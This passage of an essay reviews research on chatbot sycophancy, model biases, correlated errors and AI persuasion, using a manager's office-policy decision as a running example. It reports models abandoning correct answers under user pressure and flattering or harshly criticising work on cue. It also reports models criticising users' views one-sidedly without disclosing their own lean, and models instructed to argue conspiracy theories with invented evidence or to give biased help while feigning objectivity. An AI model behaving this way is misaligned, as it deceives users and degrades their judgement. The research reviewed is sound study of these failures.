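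This fits the earlier Stanford finding that people are more open to opposing views from an AI. But a person who listens without arguing may accept a bad argument as readily as a good one.

An AI's manner may also affect whether people listen to it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* reports four experiments in which Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people liked humanlike AI more but were more likely to do what a robotic-sounding AI told them.

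Discounting disagreement is an especially harmful mistake when the AI is sycophantic. Suppose half of the manager's plans are sound, and a chatbot approves 90% of her sound plans and 60% of her flawed ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to 60% (0.9 / 1.5), while an objection lowers it to 20% (0.1 / 0.5). An objection is much stronger evidence than approval because this chatbot seldom objects to a sound plan. If she grows more confident whenever it approves and ignores its objections, she will become surer of her flawed plans as well as her sound ones.

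### How sycophantic models were in late 2026

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026. In each of 390 conversations, another AI played a user who sent five messages and pressed for agreement. Suppose the user wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A model would fail if it first said there was no evidence of this, then called the delay deliberate just because the user insisted.

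Without special instructions, the models failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. In 94% of the failures the researchers identified, the model gave way only after its first reply.

These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because the researchers designed the conversations to be difficult and tended to keep the harder ones. When Anthropic looked at real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *FIGS*, because Anthropic used its own automatic classifier to judge its own model.

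Models also still abandon correct answers when users object. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth ran a similar test in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three abandoned correct answers. The UNESCO report doesn't give separate results for each model, so users can't look up how their own model did.

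### Asking in ways that reduce sycophancy

The simplest approach is for the user to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as statements of varying certainty and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy.

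Questions drew almost no agreement from the model. Statements scored about 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale, and scores rose with the user's certainty, so "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe". Some of this difference is unavoidable because a model can't agree with an opinion the user hasn't stated, but that is also why questions are useful to someone who wants an independent answer.

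Dubois and colleagues then tested ways to reduce sycophantic responses to statements. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped, but telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering helped more. In the best method, one model rewrote the statement as a question, and a second model received only that question, without the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" did little, so the manager wouldn't gain much by attributing her view to someone else.

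She can get most of the same benefit by starting a new conversation and asking, "How do two and four required office days compare for a team like this one?" She should also turn off any memory of earlier chats, which may include her opinion. Since models tend to shift toward the user's view later in a conversation, she should take the first answer seriously and, if she disagrees, add new evidence instead of repeating her objection.

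A user who wants feedback on a document is better off not saying who wrote it or what she thinks of it. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without such remarks. Among the comparisons that showed any difference, the ordinary model's feedback was more positive in 95% when the user said she really liked the piece, and in 80% when she said she had written it. When she said she hadn't written it, the figure was 46%, close to the 50% expected if the remark had no effect.

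Another approach is to describe a dispute twice, in separate conversations, once from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 disputes in which Reddit users had judged the original writer not at fault. In 25% of them, the ordinary model cleared both the writer and the other person. If the manager gets this result, she knows the verdict depended on who told the story, and she can disregard it.

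Telling the model to put accuracy first lowered that figure only to 19%, although the same instruction had greatly improved its answers to factual questions. People usually describe a dispute in a way that makes them look reasonable, and a model given only one side has little to check it against. Consistent answers don't prove the model is right, because it could make the same mistake both times.

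Direct instructions can work well against pressure to agree with the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64% to 7%. But the replies often became cold, ignoring worries or distress the user had shared. In conversations designed to test for this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of the coldness and still cut sycophancy by about half or more. But the researchers had tuned those instructions to their own test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

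### Criticism invented because the user asked for it

A model that tells users what they want to hear may also invent faults for a user who wants criticism. Illingworth describes showing a poem to an AI tool, which praised it. When he said the poem was trash, the tool agreed.

The feedback experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. When the user said she really disliked a piece of work, the ordinary model's feedback on the same work became harsher in 98% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Instructing the model to put accuracy first lowered this only to 93%. The same instruction reduced the effect of saying "I really like" much more, from 95% to 65%. It may be easier to stop a model from praising on request than from criticising on request, though these figures measure only how often the feedback changed, not by how much.

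Saying that you dislike something isn't quite the same as asking for criticism, and no study seems to have directly tested how often models invent faults when someone asks for them. *FIGS* required both praise and criticism to match the evidence, and asking for accuracy reduced violations of that rule. But the simulated users mostly wanted support, so little in the conversations would have led the models to invent faults.

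Asking a chatbot for criticism also makes its objections much less informative. In the earlier example, the chatbot objected to only 10% of the manager's sound plans, so an objection was a strong warning. Suppose she asks it to find what is wrong with each plan, and it criticises 95% of her sound plans and 98% of her flawed ones. After reading its criticism of a plan, she should put the chance that the plan is sound at about 49%, barely below the 50% she started with.

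A user can test whether a chatbot invents faults by giving it the plan for an old project that finished on time and within budget, leaving out the outcome, and asking for criticism in exactly the same words she used for her new plan. If it reports as many "serious" problems in the old plan as in the new one, she can ignore how many it finds and how severe it makes them sound. She can still check specific claims against her records, such as that both plans depend on a supplier who missed two deadlines last year.

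## Biases the model brings of its own

Rewording a request can make a chatbot less likely to tell the manager what she wants to hear, but it won't remove errors the model makes regardless of what she believes. LLMs learn from text people wrote. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that these models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in that text. A model may therefore repeat a common mistake to everyone who asks.

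### A preference for leaving things as they are

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models recommended inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could change a model's advice about the same act.

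*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in 13 models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the model decides whether the driver will tell the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model decides whether the driver will intervene. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, so its answers can't come from a consistent view of whether the deer should die.

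The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the small open model Gemma 3 12B. It was 12% for Grok 4.3 and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to provoke the bias. With randomly selected dilemmas, the average for the eight models in their main test fell from 30% to 17%. A model with a low rate can still be biased. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs.

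In this test "no" always meant doing nothing, so a habit of answering "no" would look exactly like omission bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The models' advice clearly depends on irrelevant details, but it is less clear how much of the apparent omission bias is a preference for inaction.

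A related bias is to favour whatever is already in place. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. The study gave chatbots dilemmas such as whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. Chatbots recommended a policy 70% of the time when it already existed, but only 34% when it was new.

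ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) bases these figures on 28,800 replies from six chatbots, and only about 6% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered. Two newer models showed the same pattern, but advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. Some preference for existing policies may be sensible, because repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own.

The manager who is reluctant to give up her £40,000 scheduling system could find that a chatbot also favours keeping it because it is already in place. She can check by asking in two separate conversations, saying in one that she has the paid system and is considering the free one, and in the other the reverse. If the chatbot advises keeping the current system both times, its advice depends on which system she has, not on which works better.

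A model can also slant the material it summarises. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. A manager who reads only a chatbot's summary of her staff survey could miss the complaints.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

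An obvious remedy is to warn the model about bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all old models by now. Without a warning, the models chose the first option in a list 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When they compared two items, 30 to 66% of their choices depended on the order. The table shows how instructions against bias changed their scores.

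| Kind of bias | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in a list | +40.5 points |
| Social | Assuming a stereotype when the text doesn't say | +5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of where it appears | −1.1 points |
| Judgement | Moving an estimate towards an irrelevant number | −4.4 points |

A positive change means less bias. The instructions greatly reduced one kind of bias but slightly worsened judgement biases, which include anchoring and sunk costs. People asking for help with a decision are likely to care about these. The score for judgement biases measures how often the model gives the same answer as it did when nothing in the question was misleading, so the loss of 4.4 points means its answers became less consistent.

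The large gain may be partly an artefact of how Huang and colleagues calculated it. They subtracted the score under a biased prompt from the score under a neutral one, so the figures may overstate what a warning adds to an ordinary request. The results may differ between biases because a model can follow "ignore the order" directly, whereas a warning about anchoring doesn't specify what the estimate should be. People have the same difficulty with general warnings.

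### Opinions the model doesn't mention

Models also lean towards one side of questions that have no correct answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave 220 such questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. They first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

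When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, whichever side they had chosen before. But their earlier choices affected how they helped users with a decision. In one set of conversations, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their earlier choice, and in 16% when it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view.

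The models differed most clearly on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user's lean, Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in about 88% of its replies, and Grok 4.6 argued for its own position more than the others did. Criticism from a chatbot may therefore reflect the model's bias about four office days more than any flaw in the manager's reasoning. Asking for the best case for each side in separate conversations avoids most of this problem. It also helps when a model leans the same way as the manager, and so is much less likely to criticise her view.

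### When the user and the AI make the same mistakes

Suppose the manager and a chatbot each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 80% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 640 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 40 (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 680 questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right. If the chatbot makes exactly the same errors as she does, they agree on all 1,000 questions, but only 80% of the shared answers are right.

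| Relation between their errors | How often an agreed answer is right | How many of her 200 mistakes the chatbot contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 160 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 86% | 80 |
| Identical | 80% | 0 |

The chatbot is equally accurate in all three rows, so a test of its accuracy would not show how many of her mistakes it can catch. It is least likely to catch mistakes that are also common in the text it learned from, and its agreement will make her surer of them.

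Hills, for example, asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice effect", the popular idea that people with more options are less likely to choose anything, or are less satisfied. The reply explained the effect and cited a famous experiment with jam, but left out an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of "virtually zero". Hills suggests that models overstate findings like this because papers cite the original result far more often than the later doubts. A manager who had read about the jam experiment would probably take the reply as confirmation.

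### An AI with the opposite bias

If shared errors are the problem, an AI that errs in the opposite direction might help. *Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, 2025) tested this with 512 people in Japan. Participants saw images of dark and light tiles representing a patient's cells, and had to call the patient "positive" if more than half of the area was dark. Most people tended to overestimate the dark area, calling some images positive that were less than half dark.

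Each participant judged 82 images alone, then 82 with advice from a fictional AI, then 82 alone again. The researchers gave the AI one of five cut-offs. The table's second column shows the point at which people switched from "negative" to "positive" while they had the advice. Ideally, this would be 50%. The last column covers only the hardest images, which were 43 to 53% dark.

| AI says "positive" above | People's average cut-off | Correct on hard images |
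|---|---|---|
| 40% dark | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% dark | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% dark (accurate) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% dark | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% dark | 49.2% | 70.2% |

The AIs that underestimated brought people's cut-offs closest to 50%, but people with the accurate AI still got the most images right. The choice of hard images favours the underestimating AIs. Seven of the eleven percentages from 43 to 53 are below half and only three are above, so an AI could do well by calling them all negative, as both underestimating versions did. The researchers found a clear change from the first round only for the overestimating AIs, which made people worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI that shares people's bias does harm than that one with the opposite bias helps.

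People also tended to trust an AI that shared their bias. The more someone overestimated in the first round, the more they trusted an AI that overestimated and the less they trusted one that underestimated, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. A user who thinks a chatbot's judgement is sound may just have the same bias.

It would be hard to build such an AI for the manager. Its designers would have to know which way she errs, and by how much, before choosing its bias, and if they knew that, they could tell her directly.

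### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

When Hills followed the reply about choice with "could you be wrong?", ChatGPT brought up the failed replications and the doubts about the effect. He tried the same question on two other known weaknesses. ChatGPT had matched words such as "home" with Sara and "career" with John. After the follow-up, it said it had followed gender stereotypes. It had also answered a medical question about the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented. After the follow-up, it noted that the disorder in the medical question appeared to be fictional. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results.

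This shows that the question can bring out information missing from a first reply, but it can't help if the model's training text contains no correction. Hills also chose only cases where the first reply had a known flaw and didn't ask the question after correct replies, so a model that answers "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would have looked just as good.

A proper test would use many questions with known answers, including some the model gets right at first. Researchers would ask "could you be wrong?" after every answer, request a final answer, and count both the errors corrected and the right answers abandoned. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. If it corrects 8 of its 20 errors but abandons 8 of its 80 right answers, its score is still 80. To improve on that score, it has to correct errors at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right answers. The test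 would also need a comparison group in which the model is simply asked to answer again, because a second attempt might help by itself.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test of omission bias, although their dilemmas had no agreed right answers. They had eight models give a tentative answer, write one sentence making the strongest case against it, and then give a final answer. The average rate of omission bias rose from 30% to 40%, with increases in six models and decreases in two. The researchers think a model that starts with "no" may go on to justify that answer.

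Asking the models to think step by step before answering worked better and cut omission bias to 14%. But the share of pairs where they chose to act both times rose from 6% to 14%, so part of the bias only changed direction. The share of pairs with consistent answers rose from 64% to 72%.

Models' confidence in their own arguments isn't a reliable guide either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models became more confident as they debated, and that both sides could be highly confident of winning the same debate. The manager will learn more by asking for a specific reason an answer might be wrong, and checking it, than by asking how sure the model is.

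### Asking several models

Consulting several chatbots helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If the errors are about equally large, three models' forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 contain as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Forecasts from three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would contain as much as about 2.1. Adding more models soon stops helping, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically for models with correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.77, even an unlimited number of forecasts would contain only as much information as 1.3 independent ones.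 Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time.

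Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Keeping the conversations separate doesn't make the errors independent either. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the models had no contact, but their trading signals still agreed.

Some combinations of models do help. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models. The program gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy had little effect on its weight. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved forecasts among different models but not among copies of the same one. It also reports that giving each model different evidence reduced herding.

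Disagreement between chatbots is more useful to the manager than agreement, because it shows her a claim to check against her records. When the chatbots agree, a colleague from another department may give a better second opinion than a fourth chatbot, even if the colleague is wrong more often. The colleague may also know things that aren't in the files, such as the supplier's missed deadlines.

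## Whether changed beliefs are truer and confidence better calibrated

Suppose the manager reads a chatbot's best case for two office days and talks it over with a colleague from another department. Her estimate of the chance that two days would work as well as four rises from 40% to 70%. This moves her closer to the truth only if two days really would work as well. Whether her 70% is well calibrated is a separate question.

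Many experiments on AI and belief measure only how much people's beliefs change, because researchers can do that by asking the same question twice, without knowing the right answer.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can change a firmly held belief. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo briefly summarized the theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in total, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the model about something else.

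In the first of the two main experiments, the argument lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated conversation did. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27% of the people who had the argument in the first experiment ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. Some people didn't reply, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

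Psychologists had often argued that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they meet a need, such as the need for a sense of control. These results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. The effect doesn't seem to depend on faith in machines, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it also occurred when people thought the AI was a human. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging, which is harder because the facts about a recent event may be unclear to everyone.

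In 2026, the journal *Science* issued a formal warning about the 2024 study it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound, although the figures above predate the correction.

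Most conspiracy theories are false, so most of these people probably moved towards the truth. But the researchers told the model to persuade people that their theory was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people were responding to the truth of the arguments or just to how persuasive they were.

### Arguing people into them

To separate the two, researchers need an AI that argues both for and against false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for them nearly always meant misleading people. The table shows the average change in belief on the same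 scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the model misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version argued for the theories just as readily. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o argued for this with invented evidence.

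The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. With the first model, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to mostly give it up.

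People didn't seem to notice which kind of AI they had. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading AI's arguments as somewhat stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and rated the two versions as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI may have had an advantage because it partly agreed with them. The paper also reports a pooled analysis in which people preferred the AI that argued against the theories, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings.

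Moving people equally far towards and away from the truth makes their beliefs slightly less accurate on average. Someone who is 55% sure of a false theory, the average starting point in the first experiment, has a Brier score of 0.55², or 0.30, on that question. If an AI talks her down to 43%, her score improves to 0.18, but if it talks her up to 69%, her score worsens to 0.48. These average 0.33, which is worse than her original score. Because the Brier score squares the error, a move away from the truth worsens the score more than an equal move towards the truth improves it.

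### Which safeguards helped

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief when it argued for the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely weakened its arguments against them. The share of plainly false claims among its arguments for the theories fell from about 23% to 6%. The instruction also made the model less likely to argue for a theory when assigned to. It didn't do so in 15% of those conversations, and often ended up arguing the opposite once it had started listing facts. Belief fell by 14 points in the conversations where it didn't support the theory.

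Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the overall average. A model can do this by picking true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle worked similarly, since every sequence people saw fit the rule. So checking each fact a chatbot gives her would not fully protect the manager.

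The researchers told all four newer models that they could invent evidence, but GPT-5.2, unlike the other three, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory more often, so belief in it fell by 14 points. When the other three models argued for a theory, between 41% and 89% of their factual claims were false. Newer versions have since replaced all four, but the result shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses such requests.

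Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft dropped to 10%. However, the correction came immediately and with an explicit warning, which users of ordinary chatbots don't get. People may also have simply followed whichever AI they had talked to last.

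People with greater trust in AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

People apparently need to be surer of a claim to endorse it publicly than to rate it higher in a survey. The last experiment asked them to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it.

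### What persuasion leaves open

If an AI can move people about as far from the truth as towards it, a person's change of mind can't show that the AI has corrected a bias. Even when the new belief is true, the person may have accepted it for reasons that would also have led her to accept a false one.

In the 2024 experiments, after an AI argued against one conspiracy theory, people's belief in 15 widespread theories also fell by about 3 points on average. This could suggest that they had become more critical in general, but a general improvement in reasoning would not explain why, in the 2026 experiments, an AI arguing for one theory raised belief in others. People may instead have changed their view of how common conspiracies are, in whichever direction the AI pushed them.

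The manager can check how easily she is persuaded on a subject. If the case for two office days raised her confidence from 40% to 70%, she could start a new conversation and ask the same model for the best case for four days. If that takes her back to 40%, neither figure is much evidence about office days, and she would do better to look at last year's delivery dates.

### Following an AI's wrong guesses

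Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how people might check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. They used questions with known answers, so they could tell when people were moving towards the truth. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four difficult two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, and then revised their answers.

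The researchers had already asked the model each question directly and recorded its guess. They chose each participant's four questions so that the model's guess was right on exactly three, and told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

On average, the probability people gave to the AI's guess rose from 53% to 81%. It rose even when the guess was wrong, though by less than when it was right. The researchers measured these changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Log-odds allow comparison between changes that start from different probabilities. For example, going from 50% to 70% and going from 90% to 95% are both changes of about 0.8.

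People moved by 1.51 in log-odds towards right guesses and by 0.80 towards wrong ones. Someone who began at 50% would move to 82% for a right guess and 69% for a wrong one. So people could partly tell good guesses from bad ones, but still ended up believing many of the bad ones.

The AI guessed wrong on one question for each person, or 192 in total. People got 72 of these right, or about 38%, compared with 55% of all the questions before they talked to the AI. That suggests the AI made them worse on the questions it got wrong, although those questions may also have been harder.

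In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI supported the right answer even though its original guess had been wrong, so the person only had to follow it. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the AI's answers, worked out the right answer from the information in them, or both. Asking the same question in different ways can therefore expose a mistake. This would work less well with a model that is consistently wrong, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

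Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much as the manager might ask for the best case on each side. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. They followed the AI's guess less and were more often right when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned the second comparison.

People who read both sides had Brier scores about 14% worse than those of people who hadn't seen the arguments. The AI was right three times out of four, and they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. In the Oregon experiment, writing down objections also made people less confident in general. That helped the Oregon participants because they had been overconfident, but lower confidence made scores worse here.

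### Checking the answer afterwards

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better resources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. If a chatbot tells the manager that a project will take six months and lists five tasks, she may confirm that four of them are necessary and become more confident in the six-month estimate, though she has learned nothing about how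 long the tasks take.

Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as freelancers who got it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

This is another reason for the manager to write down her own view before she asks. Someone who reads the AI's answer before doing her own research may end up looking for evidence to support it rather than trying to answer the question.

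### More accurate and more overconfident

AI can also improve people's answers while making their confidence less accurate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested this with yes-or-no reasoning questions that a program generated from facts in Wikipedia's database. People working alone were slightly overconfident, getting 66% right but thinking they had got 70% right. The models were much more overconfident. GPT-4o got 63% right, but its average confidence was 94%.

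In a second experiment, people answered each question, saw a model's answer, and could then change their answer and confidence. Some also saw how confident the model was. The answers came from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all now old models.

| What people saw | Change in overconfidence | Resulting overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | +4.2 points | about 8 points |
| The model's answer and its confidence | +7.6 points | about 12 points |

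Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but confidence rose more. Seeing the model's confidence made people surer of themselves but not significantly more accurate, as one would expect if they trusted an inflated number.

AI help that makes people more accurate but also more overconfident can still be beneficial overall. If everyone gave the same confidence on every question, the Brier score, where lower is better, would be p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the share of right answers and c is the stated confidence. With 66% right and 70% confidence, the score is 0.226. If the AI raises these to 72% and 80%, the score improves to 0.208, and with 72% and 84% it is 0.216. In both cases, the gain in accuracy outweighs the added overconfidence, so someone looking only at the Brier score would miss the harm to people's calibration.

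Overconfidence matters more when people act on it. If the manager is too sure of a delivery date, she may promise it to a client or turn down a contractor she will need. Sun and colleagues show mathematically that when people invest according to their estimated chance of success, the losses from extra overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of better answers.

People who initially had below-average confidence in an answer gained 8.6 points of accuracy from seeing the model's answer, but also became 7 points more overconfident. Those with above-average confidence hardly changed in either respect. Yet in the first experiment, people who were 100% sure of an answer were right only 81% of the time. Mistakes made with full confidence are most likely to be blind spots, and simply showing people an AI's answer did little to improve the answers they felt surest about.

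### How people rate their own work with AI

Sun and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, but people also form an overall impression of how well they have done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Participants used an AI to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference group who worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Participants who knew more about AI tended to judge their scores less accurately.

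One possible reason is that a fluent explanation makes a problem seem easier than it is. A user who follows each step may feel that she solved it herself, and not realise that she would have followed a wrong explanation just as easily.

Using AI doesn't always make people overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. All five groups did better on average than they had predicted. Learners who had not used AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had used it without extra support did so by 0.53. The differences between the groups could be due to chance.

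The researchers also measured how well learners could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It averaged 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, while guessing would give 0.5. This difference could be due to chance too.

The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because participants judged different things. The law school participants rated work they had done with an AI's help, while the learners predicted how they would perform on a test. The reference group in the first experiment was also not randomly assigned. It is too early to say that AI generally makes people worse at judging themselves, but the manager has reason to be suspicious if she feels unusually competent right after solving a problem with a chatbot.

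### Forecasting with an assistant

When people forecast real events, neither they nor the AI can look up the answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant helps people forecast. Nearly 1,000 people each made six forecasts. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like the best human forecasters. Others had a version instructed to give biased help "while pretending that you are objective and reasonable". A control group had an older model that didn't offer forecasts.

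People who used either assistant made forecasts that were, on average, about a quarter more accurate than the control group's. One question had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was a little over 40% with the good assistant and a little under 30% with the biased one.

In one comparison, people who used the deliberately bad forecaster did better than both other groups, and most of their advantage came from making fewer wildly wrong forecasts. Even a biased estimate can help someone who has no idea whether a quantity is in the hundreds or the millions, as long as the estimate has roughly the right number of digits. As with BIT's question about births, people lacked information, and getting it improved their answers whether or not they had a bias.

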